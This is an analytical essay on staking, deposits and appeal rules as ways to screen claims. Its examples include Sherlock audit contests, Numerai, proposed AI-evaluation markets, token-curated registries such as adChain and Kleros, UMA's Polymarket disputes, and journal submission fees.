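Sherlock's *Juging Contests* records three such appeals in a contest on the code of OpenQ, a system for funding bounties and competitions. The entrants staked 52, 50 and 27 USDC, and Sherlock rejected all three appeals. Two entrants argued that Sherlock should treat one rewarded finding as a duplicate of another. The third wanted his own report grouped with a finding that had earned a high-severity reward, and also argued that this finding deserved only medium severity.

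Contests encourage appeals like these because entrants share a fixed pool. Suppose ten researchers each report a different high-severity fault and split $50,000. If one of them persuades the judge to throw out a rival's finding, the remaining nine each get $5,556 instead of $5,000. With 52 USDC at stake, the appeal is worth making if its chance of success is above about 9%. With nothing at stake, almost any chance would be enough. In an ordinary bug bounty, a researcher has much less to gain by attacking another's report.

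Entrants did not need the money up front because it came out of their future winnings. However, an entrant who had won nothing and did not plan to return could appeal without risking anything.

Sherlock later changed the stake for appeals from money to reputation, probably in November 2024, when its *Criteria Changelog* lists a change to the judging process. An appeal then required two points of signal, which Sherlock kept even if the appeal succeeded, so the stake had changed from a deposit to the equivalent of a fee.

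Losing two points matters little to an established judge, whose score can reach 1,000. It matters more to a newcomer, because a judge needs at least 10 points to take part in community judging, and someone with exactly 10 would lose that right after one appeal. Entrants usually earned their first points from a valid finding, so if a judge wrongly rejected the only finding an entrant had ever submitted, that entrant might have had no points. Sherlock's rules don't make clear whether she could still appeal.

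Two rival platforms distinguish between defending one's own finding and attacking someone else's. Rao, in *How does competition escalation work?*, sets out Cantina's rules as of August 2026. CodeHawks, a contest platform run by the security company Cyfrin, explains its rules in Cyfrin's *What are Appeals?*

| Platform | Cost of an appeal | Appeals about other people's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock, early 2023 | A sum in USDC, lost if the appeal fails | Allowed |
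| Sherlock, early 2026 | Two points of signal, lost in every case | Only with at least 100 points |
| Cantina | Possible $100 fine from future contest earnings if the appeal is invalid | Not allowed |
| CodeHawks | No stated charge | Only with $200 in past earnings and 20% of submissions valid |

CodeHawks's rules are the easiest on newcomers, who can always appeal decisions on their own findings. Entrants are the most likely to know when a judge has misunderstood their work, and each has only a limited number of findings to appeal. They need a track record to challenge rivals' findings, and they can't get one by opening a new account. Cantina's ban on challenging others' findings is simpler, but entrants can't formally object when they notice that a judge has rewarded a false finding.

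### Putting the judge's pay at risk

Most staking rules charge only the submitter when a submission is wrong. Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role* describes an older rule under which the lead judge also lost money for mistakes. Sherlock divided the number of successful appeals by the number of submissions, multiplied the result by ten and cut the judge's base fee by that proportion. Two successful appeals in a contest with 200 submissions cost the judge 10% of the fee.

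The lead judge commented on appeals, but Sherlock decided them. A judge who decided appeals and also lost money when they succeeded would have a financial reason to reject them all.

The formula weakened the penalty for mistakes when junk reports were common, which was also when the judge had more to read and was more likely to miss something. In a contest with 1,000 submissions, the same two mistakes cost the judge only 2%, even if all 800 extra reports were worthless and easy to dismiss. Dividing by the number of valid or disputed findings would have avoided this.

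Sherlock's 2026 description of the role no longer mentions the penalty. By then, the lead judge reviewed appeals against their own decisions, and a second judge from Sherlock overturned the result only if it was clearly wrong.

### Deposits and appeals in Sherlock's bug bounties

Sherlock's continuing bug bounties have stricter entry requirements than its contests did. According to Sherlock's *Bug Bounties*, most of them require researchers to post collateral with each report, and the amount varies by programme. Researchers lose this collateral if the bug was already publicly known or an earlier audit had reported it.

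Sherlock does not explain why contests and bounties differ. One likely reason is that a contest has a closing date and sets aside part of its pool to pay for judging, while a bounty can receive reports indefinitely. Sherlock could also withhold contest entrants' winnings, whereas a researcher may report a single bug to a bounty and never return.

In the bounties, a researcher or client who disagrees with Sherlock's first decision can pay $1,000 to appeal to a seven-member committee, according to Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution*. Whoever loses there can pay about $15,000 to appeal to UMA, a system that also settles prediction markets. The rules don't mention refunds, so the following figures treat both payments as fees.

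| Reward in dispute | Chance of success needed at $1,000 | Chance needed at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | 15% |
| $20,000 | 5% | 75% |
| $5,000 | 20% | Never pays |
| $1,000 | Never pays | Never pays |

It is reasonable for a researcher with a $100,000 claim to pay $1,000 for an appeal, but for minor bugs the first decision is in practice final. An unpaid critic has no money to win at any level. Clients can also appeal, and a company that owes $100,000 can usually afford the $1,000 more easily than the researcher can.

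Sherlock is unusually open about its own bias in these cases. It takes a fee equal to 10% of each reward, so it has a financial interest in accepting reports. A developer that judges its own bounty has the opposite incentive, because it saves money by rejecting them. Sherlock offers the two higher levels partly because of this conflict of interest.

### Numerai's stakes on predictions

Numerai gives data scientists free stock market data, with company names and the meaning of the variables disguised. The data scientists train machine-learning models on the data and submit predictions, which Numerai combines into a single "Meta Model" that guides its trading. Submitting is free, but people who want to earn money stake NMR, a cryptocurrency that Numerai created, on their predictions.

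Numerai's 2017 white paper presented staking as a remedy for overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in old data and so does badly on new data. Contests that rank entrants on a fixed set of test data encourage overfitting, since an entrant can try many models at almost no cost and submit whichever happens to score best. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of looking good on the test, someone who tries 100 unrelated worthless models has a 99% chance of finding at least one that looks good.

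The white paper proposed an auction to make entrants reveal which models they trusted. Each entrant offered a stake of s tokens and named c, the number of tokens she would risk to win one dollar. Numerai ranked the entrants from the highest c to the lowest and waited for new market data. It then went down the list until the prize money ran out, paying s/c dollars to each entrant whose predictions had beaten random guessing and burning the stake of each entrant whose predictions had not. Entrants further down the list won nothing and kept their stakes.

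If a token is worth e dollars and the entrant thinks her model has a chance p of beating the benchmark, her expected gain is

p(s/c) − (1 − p)se

which is positive when

p > ce / (1 + ce).

Here ce is the number of dollars an entrant risks to win one dollar. Someone who risks $4 to win $1 must believe her model has more than an 80% chance of success, while someone who risks 25 cents need only believe the chance is more than 20%. A high bid wins less per token, but Numerai is more likely to reach it before the money runs out, so an entrant who trusts her model has a reason to bid high.

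As with bug reports, p is the entrant's own estimate, and an overconfident entrant will outbid a careful one with a better model. Numerai has an advantage because it scores predictions repeatedly, so overconfident entrants keep losing tokens until they lower their stakes or run out. A researcher who reports two bugs a year gets far less practice at judging her own chances.

Numerai later replaced the auction with a simpler rule. In the 2024 version, it scored each set of predictions after about a month on how well they matched stock returns and how much they added to the Meta Model. The entrant's stake grew or shrank by at most 5% per round, and Numerai burned any losses. Numerai also weighted predictions in the Meta Model in proportion to the stake behind them.

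This weighting favors entrants with more money as well as those with good models. If two entrants submit equally good predictions and one stakes $10,000 while the other stakes $1,000, the first has ten times the influence. The poorer entrant can still take part and build up her stake over time, but until then the fund gives her predictions less weight than their quality warrants.

Numerai also needs no adjudicator to decide whether an entrant was earnest or a finding was severe, because the market determines the result. Entrants risk bad luck instead of wrongful rejection, since a good model can lose money for months if the market behaves unusually, and they have nobody to appeal to.

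Staked models could do better than unstaked ones because people may stake only on the models they already believe are best, or because having money at risk may make them build better models. Numerai doesn't appear to have published a comparison that separates these two effects. It could ask entrants which models they want to stake on, then allow stakes on a random half of those models. Any later difference in performance between the two halves would show the effect of the incentive. The difference between the models that entrants chose but couldn't stake on and the models they didn't choose would show the effect of selection.

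Numerai may need stakes only to identify which predictions to trust. It can score thousands of predictions automatically, so it loses little by receiving bad ones. A bug bounty has to pay somebody to read each report, and it can't safely ignore a report for lacking a stake, since that report may describe a serious fault. Even if staking has worked for Numerai, that is weak evidence for requiring a deposit from everyone who reports a bug.

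### Proposed markets for AI evaluations

Ritual Foundation's *Evault* (2025) proposes stakes on tests of AI models. The foundation, which supports a blockchain project for AI, argues that people who write such tests earn almost nothing from them, so few experts write tests for fields like law or finance. It called for a team to build a market around its prototype.

The prototype runs tests inside trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that keep the test secret and can prove which program ran. The markets were only ideas when the foundation published its call. In one, Prism, anyone listing a test would stake tokens on its quality. Language models would check the test, and human experts would review difficult cases. Developers who wanted their models to reach a given score would also stake or pay to enter, and the top performers and the test's creator could share the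 pool.

The protected processor can prove that a test ran as written, but it can't show that the test measures anything useful or that its answers are correct. Reviewers would have to judge that, and they would face the same problems as any other adjudicator. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the answers, but it also prevents independent critics from finding mistakes in them, which makes the reviewers' job more important. AI Village found errors in the tests behind its own model card only after it had relied on them.

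Another problem is that a creator who receives part of the entrants' pool whether or not most models pass has little to lose from a test with wrong answers, provided the reviewers don't notice and people keep entering. To discourage this, the creator's expected loss from forfeiting the stake would have to exceed the expected income from a bad test. If a bad test would earn $2,000 and reviewers catch half of such tests, the stake would need to exceed $2,000, even if creators who are caught also lose the income. If reviewers catch one in ten, the stake would need to exceed $18,000, and few academics would put up that much.

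### A stake that anyone could withdraw in time

Even a large stake is useless if its owner can withdraw it before anyone checks the work. A researcher found this fault in Swan, software from the AI project Dria, during a CodeHawks contest with a prize pool of 21,000 USDC. Swan relies on operators called oracles, who stake tokens and then either produce answers with language models or check other operators' answers.

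CodeHawks' *No Slashing Mechanism Allows Malicious Oracles to Exit Without Consequences* describes an attack in which an operator registers one address to produce answers and another to approve them, submits false answers, collects the fees, and then unregisters both addresses and recovers both stakes. Swan's code did not delay withdrawals and had no way to confiscate a stake. Swan did require operators to do some computing work for each answer, much as Dwork and Naor had proposed for email, but this only increased the computation needed for spam, and an attacker with enough computing power could still submit false answers.

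The judge accepted the finding as valid and of medium severity, but classified it under a different underlying fault, which was that Swan let anyone become an oracle without approval. Requiring approval might have kept out some dishonest operators, but the system would no longer have been open to everyone.

The researcher instead recommended a withdrawal delay of perhaps seven days, a period in which others could dispute the answers, and a rule for confiscating the stakes of operators who had provably cheated. Swan would have needed both the delay and the confiscation rule, because with a delay alone, operators who cheated could still have withdrawn their money after a week.

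Seven days may be long enough to catch a false answer that can be checked by rerunning the model. Errors in an AI evaluation can take much longer to appear, particularly if the test is secret. If half of all bad tests are discovered while the stake is locked, a $1,000 stake deters their creators only about as much as a certain loss of $500. A longer lock would catch more bad tests, but honest creators would also have to leave their money locked for months.

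## Token-curated registries: deposits to list and to challenge

A token-curated registry is a list controlled by the votes of people who hold a cryptocurrency token, rather than by an editor. Applicants pay a deposit to join the list, and anyone can object by paying a matching deposit, in which case the token holders vote on who is right. Anyone can become a judge by buying tokens, whereas Sherlock appointed the judges in its contests. The hope is that token holders will take care over what goes on the list because a good list raises the value of their tokens.

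Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* set out the standard design in 2017. One of its examples is a list of colleges whose graduates pay off their debts within ten years on average. Students want an accurate list, colleges want to be on it, and token holders want colleges to keep buying the tokens they need to apply.

### Goldin's design

A college applies by depositing at least a minimum amount, which stays locked for as long as the college is listed. If nobody objects during a waiting period, the college joins the list, even if nobody has read the application. If somebody objects, they deposit the same amount and the token holders vote.

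Token holders vote in two stages. Each holder first submits a vote in a scrambled form that nobody else can read, then reveals it after the voting period closes, so that early votes can't influence later ones. Each revealed vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. The losing party forfeits its deposit, part of which goes to the winning party and the rest to the voters who backed the winner. Voters on the losing side neither gain nor lose anything.

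With deposits of 100 tokens and half of the loser's deposit going to the winner, the payments are as follows.

| Outcome | Applicant | Challenger | Voters on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody challenges | Joins the list, deposit stays locked | – | – |
| Voters reject the applicant | Loses 100 | Gains 50 | Share 50 |
| Voters accept the applicant | Gains 50 | Loses 100 | Share 50 |

The applicant's and challenger's deposits have to be equal because voters would otherwise earn more by ruling against whoever had deposited more. A college can also be challenged after it is listed, so one that then doubles its tuition can still lose its place and its deposit.

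Voters have an incentive to reject every applicant and keep the deposits. Goldin argues that doing so would make the voters' own tokens lose value, because nobody would read an empty list or pay to join it. He therefore insists that each registry have its own token. If applicants paid in Bitcoin, voters could take every deposit without affecting Bitcoin's price.

ConsenSys Diligence's *TCR Audit Report*, a security review of the code, points out that a listed member can leave when it learns something that threatens its deposit, but a new applicant can't withdraw, even if nobody has challenged it yet. An honest applicant who makes a mistake therefore can't withdraw to protect its deposit. The developers left this unchanged and said they would document it.

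### adChain

The best-known registry to use this design was adChain, which MetaX built for advertisers. Fraudsters set up websites, fill them with automated visitors and charge advertisers for the views. adChain was meant to list the web addresses of good publishers with human audiences. According to MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites*, MetaX considered it the first token-curated registry on the public Ethereum blockchain. A challenge required a stake of at least 100 adTokens, worth around $6 at the time, or about 6 cents each.

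The registry went live in April 2018. A year later MetaX held a two-day hackathon in Los Angeles. In the announcement, *adChain Registry 1.0 Hackathon*, MetaX asked how to give token holders better reasons to curate the list, what attacks the rules allowed, and what to change in a "possible re-deployment". These questions suggest that the registry was not working well. MetaX doesn't appear to have announced when it closed.

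There also seems to be no published count of adChain's applications, challenges or voter turnout. All of these left records on Ethereum, so someone could still count them. But the count would not show how accurate the list was, because a fake publisher that nobody challenged looks the same in those records as a real one. An outsider would have to sample the listed sites and check their visitors.

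### Why bad entries survive

A challenger who wins with probability p gains 50 tokens or loses 100, so challenging pays when

50p > 100(1 − p)

or when p is above two-thirds. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?*, an economic analysis of the mechanism, derives the same threshold and concludes that a registry can't work if no available source of information is right more than two-thirds of the time. An entry that is probably bad, but only with 60% confidence, stays on the list.

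More generally, if the winner receives a share d of the loser's deposit, the threshold is 1/(1 + d), regardless of the deposit's size. Giving the winner the whole deposit would lower the threshold to 50% but leave nothing for the voters.

The threshold rises once a challenge costs something to prepare. If gathering the evidence costs 20 tokens, the challenger needs an 80% chance of winning. If it costs 50, she can't make money even if she is certain to win.

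A challenger also has to find the bad entries, which means spending time on good ones too. Suppose voters uphold 90% of challenges to bad entries, and the winner of a challenge gets half of the loser's deposit. With deposits of $6, as at adChain's launch, she would make $2.10 on average from each bad entry she challenged. If inspecting a website costs $20 of her time, she would lose money even if every site on the list were fake. With deposits of $600, she would make $210 on average from each bad entry, and inspecting sites would be profitable if more than about one in ten were fake.

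Even large deposits therefore can't remove every bad entry. When fakes become rare, looking for them is no longer profitable, so people stop and fakes can get in again. Raising the deposit reduces the number of fakes that remain on the list, but it also requires a small honest publisher to lock up $600 indefinitely.

An applicant who lists a fake site also risks little on average. If the site has a 10% chance of being challenged and is sure to lose the challenge, the applicant's expected loss is 10 tokens, or 60 cents at 6 cents per token.

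Goldin expects holders to look for bad entries anyway, to protect the value of their tokens. That incentive might be enough for a very large holder. Suppose removing a fake site adds $1,000 to the total value of all tokens. Somebody with 1% of them gains $10 but pays the whole cost of the inspection, while the other holders gain without doing anything.

A deposit in the registry's own token loses value when the token's price falls, which is likely to happen when the list is getting worse. Goldin suggests that token holders then vote to raise the minimum deposit. But anyone can remove an entry whose deposit is below the new minimum, and the registry then refunds the full deposit. A dishonest member could wait for the minimum to rise and get its deposit back when somebody noticed the fraud, much as Swan's operators could withdraw their stakes before anyone checked their answers. Honest members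 can avoid sudden removal by depositing more than the minimum.

ConsenSys Diligence found that if no one votes on a challenge, the challenger wins, and a comment in the code says that she receives all of the tokens. The auditors thought this was probably right, though surprising. Lack of interest in a registry can therefore let a bad applicant in, but it can also make a good applicant lose its deposit if a single person objects. The applicant can protect itself by holding extra tokens and voting for itself.

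### Votes that follow the expected majority

Once a challenge starts, voters earn money for being on the winning side, even if that side is wrong. This rewards choosing a Schelling point, which is an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might all go to Grand Central Station. The truth can be a Schelling point if everyone can find it easily, but a common prejudice can also be one.

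*When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* reports that adChain's voters decided Facebook and the *New York Times* were not real publishers because most voters correctly guessed that most others disliked both companies. The paper gives no vote totals, and the motive is hard to prove. A voter could honestly have believed that Facebook is not a publisher, but it is much harder to explain the vote against the *New York Times* that way.

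The same analysis works out when voters will bother to do research. Suppose they share 50 tokens, and research gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a guess matches the majority half the time. If N equal voters do the research, it pays each of them when

(0.9 − 0.5) × 50 / N > C

where C is the cost of the research. If C is 5 tokens, up to about four voters will do it, and if it is more than 20, nobody will. At adChain's launch price, 20 tokens came to $1.20.

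Goldin thought that voters who guess would do little damage, because their guesses cancel out and a few careful voters can then decide the result. This is right if the guesses are random and no voter holds far more tokens than the rest. If 90 of 100 equal voters toss coins and the other 10 vote correctly, the correct side wins a majority about 83% of the time. But if the 90 all vote to reject out of habit, the 10 careful voters can't change the result. Goldin calls this habit "vote memeing" and considers it worse than guessing.

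Voters can reject a good entry even if they all know it is good. *Token Curated Registries* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) models one applicant, one potential challenger and a group of voters, all of whom know exactly how the new entry would change the value of a token. The model uses a later version of Goldin's rules, in which voters on the losing side forfeit a fraction of their tokens to the winning side.

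To see what goes wrong, put some numbers into their formulas. A challenger and two voters hold 1,000 tokens each, deposits are 100, half of the loser's deposit goes to the winner, and a losing voter forfeits 10% of her tokens. The new entry would make every token worth 4% more. The challenger's tokens count towards rejection, so one vote to reject is enough to keep the entry out. Each voter's holdings, valued at the token's old price, would be:

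| A voter's choice | If the other accepts | If the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1,066 | 900 |
| Reject | 1,150 | 1,025 |

Each voter earns more by rejecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore reject and end up with 1,025 each, although they would have had 1,066 each if both had accepted. The challenger also gains, ending up with 1,050, compared with 1,040 if she had not challenged the entry.

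The penalty for losing voters was meant to discourage careless voting, but in this case it makes a mistaken rejection certain. Without it, a voter who switched to rejection would have 1,050 instead of 1,150, so the two could safely agree to accept. Both rejecting would also remain stable, so the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari find that when more than two voters decide a challenge, unanimous acceptance and unanimous rejection are both always stable, and a split vote never is. Voters are better off accepting a good entry, but they may still reject it. Whether an entry is accepted could also depend on when it is submitted, because a list that is already good gains less from another good entry.

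Their proof treats each voter as too small to change the result, which doesn't fit a registry with a few large holders. They also could not derive when a challenge is certain to happen, so they assumed a threshold. They model only a single vote, but real voters who kept rejecting good entries would eventually see their tokens lose value. The model is best read as a counterexample to the claim that stakes must lead informed voters to an accurate list, but it doesn't show how often stakes fail to do so.

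The example shows who is tempted to make frivolous challenges. A challenger with 1,000 tokens may profit from excluding any entry that would raise the token's value by less than 5%. For a challenger with 100,000 tokens, the limit is 0.05%. Large holders therefore have much less reason than small ones to attack good entries for the deposit, which supports Goldin's view that large holders make better curators.

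### Control by large holders

Goldin gives more votes to people with more tokens because they have the most to lose from a bad list, and therefore the strongest reason to be diligent. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) tests this idea with a mathematical model. Each user receives a private, imperfect signal about a product's quality and submits a rating. The platform averages the ratings, weighting each by the user's tokens, and the tokens are worth more if the average is accurate.

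Token weighting generally made the result less accurate because it gave too little weight to well-informed users with few tokens and too much to poorly informed users with many. The errors disappear if every user understands the formula and exaggerates or tones down her rating to compensate. But if even one user gives her honest opinion instead, the platform can't reach the best possible accuracy, and it would often do better to count everyone equally.

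Suppose three people have equally good information, but one holds 80% of the tokens and the other two hold 10% each. If all three report what they saw, the typical error of the token-weighted average is about 41% larger than that of a plain average. The large holder's extra weight would help only if her information were considerably better than the others'.

Tsoukalas and Falk agree with Goldin that people with more tokens put in more effort. In their model, however, this is because larger holders gain more when the tokens rise in value, which would still be true if every vote counted equally. The model covers ratings rather than yes-or-no votes and has no deposits or challenges, so it applies to Goldin's argument for weighting votes by tokens but not to his whole design.

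The practical objection to equal votes is that one person can open a thousand accounts. Entriken explains in *Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits* that a headcount is meaningless on a blockchain, so registries count something that costs money instead. A registry that checked people's identities, as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now do, could give everyone an equal vote, but somebody would have to run the checks.

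**Tokens needed to control a vote.** A person with more than half of the votes controls the result. Entriken points out that a smaller share can be enough, because if a large holder announces how she will vote, some others will follow her to be on the winning side. The share she needs also falls when most holders don't vote. The table gives her minimum share of all tokens, assuming that every voter who doesn't follow her votes the other way.

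| Other voters who follow her | If everyone votes | If only a tenth of the other tokens vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.1% |
| A quarter | 33% | 4.8% |
| A third | 25% | 3.2% |
| Two in five | 17% | 2.0% |

Scrambled votes are supposed to prevent this, but a voter can reveal her choice early to prove she means it. Entriken proposes letting anyone who learns a voter's secret code cancel the vote and take her money, but concedes this may be impossible to enforce completely.

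Goldin discusses a business rival who buys a majority of a registry's tokens to fill the registry with junk. He replies that honest users can copy the registry without the attacker's tokens, leaving the attacker with an expensive stake in a list that nobody uses. This is a good answer to an open attempt at destruction, but it is not much use to one applicant who believes that a large holder cheated it out of 100 tokens, since nobody will rebuild a registry over that. Goldin also admits that an attack may cost less than it seems, because only a minority of holders are likely to vote.

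Low turnout and concentrated votes are common in other organisations that make decisions by token vote. *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) examined four large ones, Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, which run lending, investment and trading services. In most votes, a small number of participants could have changed the result. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) studied 21 such organisations and found little evidence of substantial community participation. Neither study covers registries, but if so few people vote on how to run a major financial service, more seem unlikely to vote on whether one website has real visitors.

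Ownership of a registry's tokens can also be concentrated from the start. Civil, a journalism project that planned to use a registry to identify trustworthy newsrooms, tried to raise $8 million by selling its token in 2018. The sale raised about $1.4 million, and around three-quarters of that came from ConsenSys, the company that had funded Civil, according to Nieman Lab's *Civil's token sale has failed. Now what?* (2018). Civil offered refunds and planned another sale. Had the first one gone through, a single investor would have held most of the tokens sold. The tokens were also very hard to buy, a serious problem for a project that planned to rely on journalists and readers to vote. Civil shut down in 2020.

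### UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket, a prediction market that uses UMA to settle its bets, is probably the largest current user of bonded claims of this kind. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a $750 bond, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within a short period. If a dispute reaches the final stage, holders of UMA's token vote on the outcome.

UMA is less likely than adChain to run short of challengers, because people who have bet on the event have their own money at risk. Suppose a winning challenger receives half of the other side's bond. A challenger with no bet gains $375 or loses $750 and, as before, needs a two-thirds chance of success to break even. One who would also win $10,000 on a bet if the challenge succeeds needs a chance of only about 7%. Most proposals still pass without a dispute, as expected when the result of an election or a football match is public knowledge.

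Problems arise with the few questions that people can reasonably dispute. In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not yet signed one. Polymarket traders had staked about $7 million on the question. One large holder reportedly cast around five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

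A quarter of the vote can't decide a result alone, but it can if a third of the other voters follow, as the table above shows. UMA gives them a reason to follow because it penalises voters who end up in the minority. Many of them may also have read the news and honestly thought that an agreement in principle was enough. The votes look the same in either case, so the traders who lost could not prove that anything improper had happened.

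The bonds gave no protection here because a $750 bond can discourage someone from proposing a careless answer but doesn't constrain the people who judge the dispute. A large token holder who has also placed a bet has a strong incentive to vote in their own favor when $7 million is at stake. Polymarket's users had less control over their judges than a researcher has over the company she reports a bug to, since they didn't know who the judges were.

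In August 2025, UMA limited the right to propose Polymarket outcomes to a list of people with good records, though anyone can still dispute a proposal. The restriction resembles HackerOne's accuracy requirements and should reduce careless proposals, but the same token holders still have the final vote.

### Paying voters, assigning them or drawing them by lot

Some fixes try to get more people to vote. *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) proposes creating new tokens and giving them only to holders who vote, in proportion to what they already hold. At a rate of 5% per vote, someone who skipped ten votes would end up with about 61% as many tokens as someone who started with the same number and voted every time. This would give holders a strong reason to vote but no reason to vote carefully, because someone who votes at random earns new tokens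 at the same rate as someone who does hours of research.

Ito and Tanaka (2019) instead propose linking entries to one another, as citations link papers, and using those links to determine who votes on a new entry. This would prevent a stranger from buying a vote in every decision. However, a newcomer whose work has no connection to anything on the list would probably depend on judges who know little about it.

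In Kleros Curate, a registry run by the blockchain arbitration system Kleros, applicants and challengers still post deposits, but a small jury decides the dispute according to the list's written rules. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who stake its token, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors who vote against the final majority lose part of their stake. Either side can appeal to a larger jury.

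This largely solves the turnout problem, because a few named jurors have a duty to decide and lose money if they don't. It gives only limited protection against large holders. The table shows how often a holder with a given share of the jurors' stakes would have a majority on a jury.

| Jury size | Holder with 30% of stakes | Holder with 60% of stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
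| 15 | 5% | 79% |

The holder with 30% of the tokens would always win an open vote in which only a tenth of the other tokens took part. Under Kleros's system she would usually lose, and an appeal would make her defeat more likely. But against someone with 60% of the stakes, the honest side would pay for a larger jury with each appeal, and each larger jury would be more likely to rule against it.

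Jurors also still earn money by agreeing with each other. Written rules help because they give jurors something other than popular opinion to agree on. A juror asked whether Facebook meets a written definition of a publisher has less reason to consider whether other jurors like Facebook.

Stake Curate, a later Kleros design, deals with several weaknesses of the older registries. A challenger has to name the rule an entry breaks, and she loses if her reason is wrong or unclear, even if the entry is bad. The system burns about 5% of the stakes in a dispute. Without the burn, the owner of a bad entry could challenge it herself, keep other challengers out while the case was open, and collect most of the forfeited money. A list can also set a smaller penalty for honest mistakes than for attempts at fraud. This is close to what Cohen wanted for bug reports, except that the challenger chooses the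 category and jurors decide whether it applies.

Stake Curate also protects listed members from rule changes. If a list's manager changes the policy, nobody can challenge existing entries until their owners resubmit them under the new one. Otherwise, a dishonest manager could suddenly tighten the rules and collect deposits from members who had met the old standard.

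## Submission fees in academic publishing

Economics and finance journals charge submission fees, which they normally keep even if they reject the paper. Many open-access journals instead charge only for papers they publish. This does little to discourage weak manuscripts, because rejected authors pay nothing.

Journal editors reject clearly unsuitable manuscripts themselves, which is called desk rejection, and send the rest to referees, who are usually unpaid academics. AI has made manuscripts easier to write but has not added referees. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to desk-reject.

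### Who charges, and how much

In July 2026 the economist Johan Fourie used AI search agents to look up the submission fees of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited manuscripts. In *The Price of Submission* (2026), Fourie found that 113 of them (22.6%) charged a fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143, and the average among the 54 charging journals in the top hundred was $258.

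The agents probably made few mistakes about the journals that charge. A second automated search of 146 of the entries differed from the first on whether a fee existed in only five cases. The entries recording no fee are less certain, because for 337 journals the agents found no mention of one. Seven journals remained unresolved, and counting them all as charging would raise the share that charge to 24%.

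Top finance journals charge more. *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025) lists current fees of $850 at the *Journal of Financial Economics*, $462 at the *Journal of Finance* and $430 at the *Review of Financial Studies*. An author whose papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance at the *Journal of Financial Economics* would pay an average of $8,500 in fees per accepted paper.

About a third of the Elsevier and Wiley journals in Fourie's census charge submission fees, compared with 3% at Springer Nature and 7% at Taylor & Francis. A fee may therefore reflect a publisher's habits as much as a journal's workload. Some journals also require authors to join a society. *Econometrica* charges society members $125 for every submission, while the *Journal of Risk & Insurance* takes submissions only from members and doesn't charge them.

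Submission fees remain uncommon outside economics, finance and accounting. *Is it time to finally get serious about submission charges* (2020), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, compared them to university application fees, which bring in money and also save staff from reading hopeless applications. Its author admitted to having wrongly predicted for years that most journals would adopt them.

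### Where a discouraged manuscript goes

Authors usually submit a rejected paper to another journal. Leslie (2005), in *Are delays in academic publishing necessary?*, points out that if submitting cost nothing and journals decided immediately, an author would do best to start with the most prestigious journal and work down. In practice, authors wait months for a decision and may submit to only one journal at a time, so they lose time if they try a top journal with a paper that has no chance there.

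Fourie's model puts the fee and the wait into one calculation. Let V be what publication in this journal is worth to the author, C what she expects to gain by going straight to the next journal down, and p her estimate of the chance of acceptance. Waiting shrinks later gains to a fraction δ of their value and has a direct cost w. The attempt is worth

δ[C + p(V − C)] − C − w

and she submits if this is at least as large as the fee.

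Suppose V is $10,000, C is $4,000 and p is 10%. If the journal decided immediately, the attempt would be worth $600. If the wait reduces later gains by 5% and costs another $100, the attempt would be worth $270, so a $300 fee would deter her.

A slow journal therefore needs a smaller fee to hold submissions to the same number. Suppose 1,000 authors have these values of V and C, their chances of acceptance are spread evenly from zero to 100%, and the journal has enough referees for 800 papers. The journal has to deter everyone whose chance is below 20%, which takes a fee of $1,200 with immediate decisions but only $840 with the wait. Slow decisions can deter many authors even when a journal charges no fee.

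A fee deters the authors who gain least from submitting, and some of them may be strong authors with other good outlets. Suppose again that decisions are immediate, and that a second author has a 20% chance at the journal, twice that of the first, but her next-best option is worth $8,000, only $2,000 less than the journal. Her attempt is worth 20% of that $2,000, or $400, compared with $600 for the first author. A $500 fee would therefore deter only the second author, who has the better paper. This is a conjecture, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

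A fee that shortens one journal's queue may lengthen another's. In Fourie's simplest case, authors send a rejected paper to another journal with probability r and try at most five journals. They submit a paper 1.94 times on average if r is one half, and five times if they always resubmit until they reach the limit. Suppose a fee keeps 200 papers away from a top journal that sends half of its submissions to referees and needs 2.5 reports on each. That journal needs 250 fewer reports, but the total across all journals falls only if the 200 authors try fewer journals, or journals that ask for fewer reports.

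Fourie could not estimate how often this happens, because journals don't publish where their rejected papers go. Only two of the top 200 entries in the ranking gave a total number of referee reports.

Lower-ranked journals also protect authors, since a good paper that a fee keeps out of one journal will probably appear in another. Someone who finds a fault in a company's product has no such alternative, because only that company can fix it.

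### A moderate fee with a moderate delay

If a fee burdened every author equally, a single price could separate strong papers from weak ones. In the model in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, this works when the cost of submitting to a high-ranking journal is more than the expected gain from submitting a weak paper and less than the expected gain from submitting a strong one. If acceptance there is worth $6,000 more than the alternative, and the chances are 2% for a weak paper and 20% for a strong one, any cost between $120 and $1,200 would separate them.

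In *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, Cotton (2013) modelled authors who differ in how much they mind paying and how much they mind waiting. He concluded that journal quality is highest when the journal combines a moderate fee with a moderate delay.

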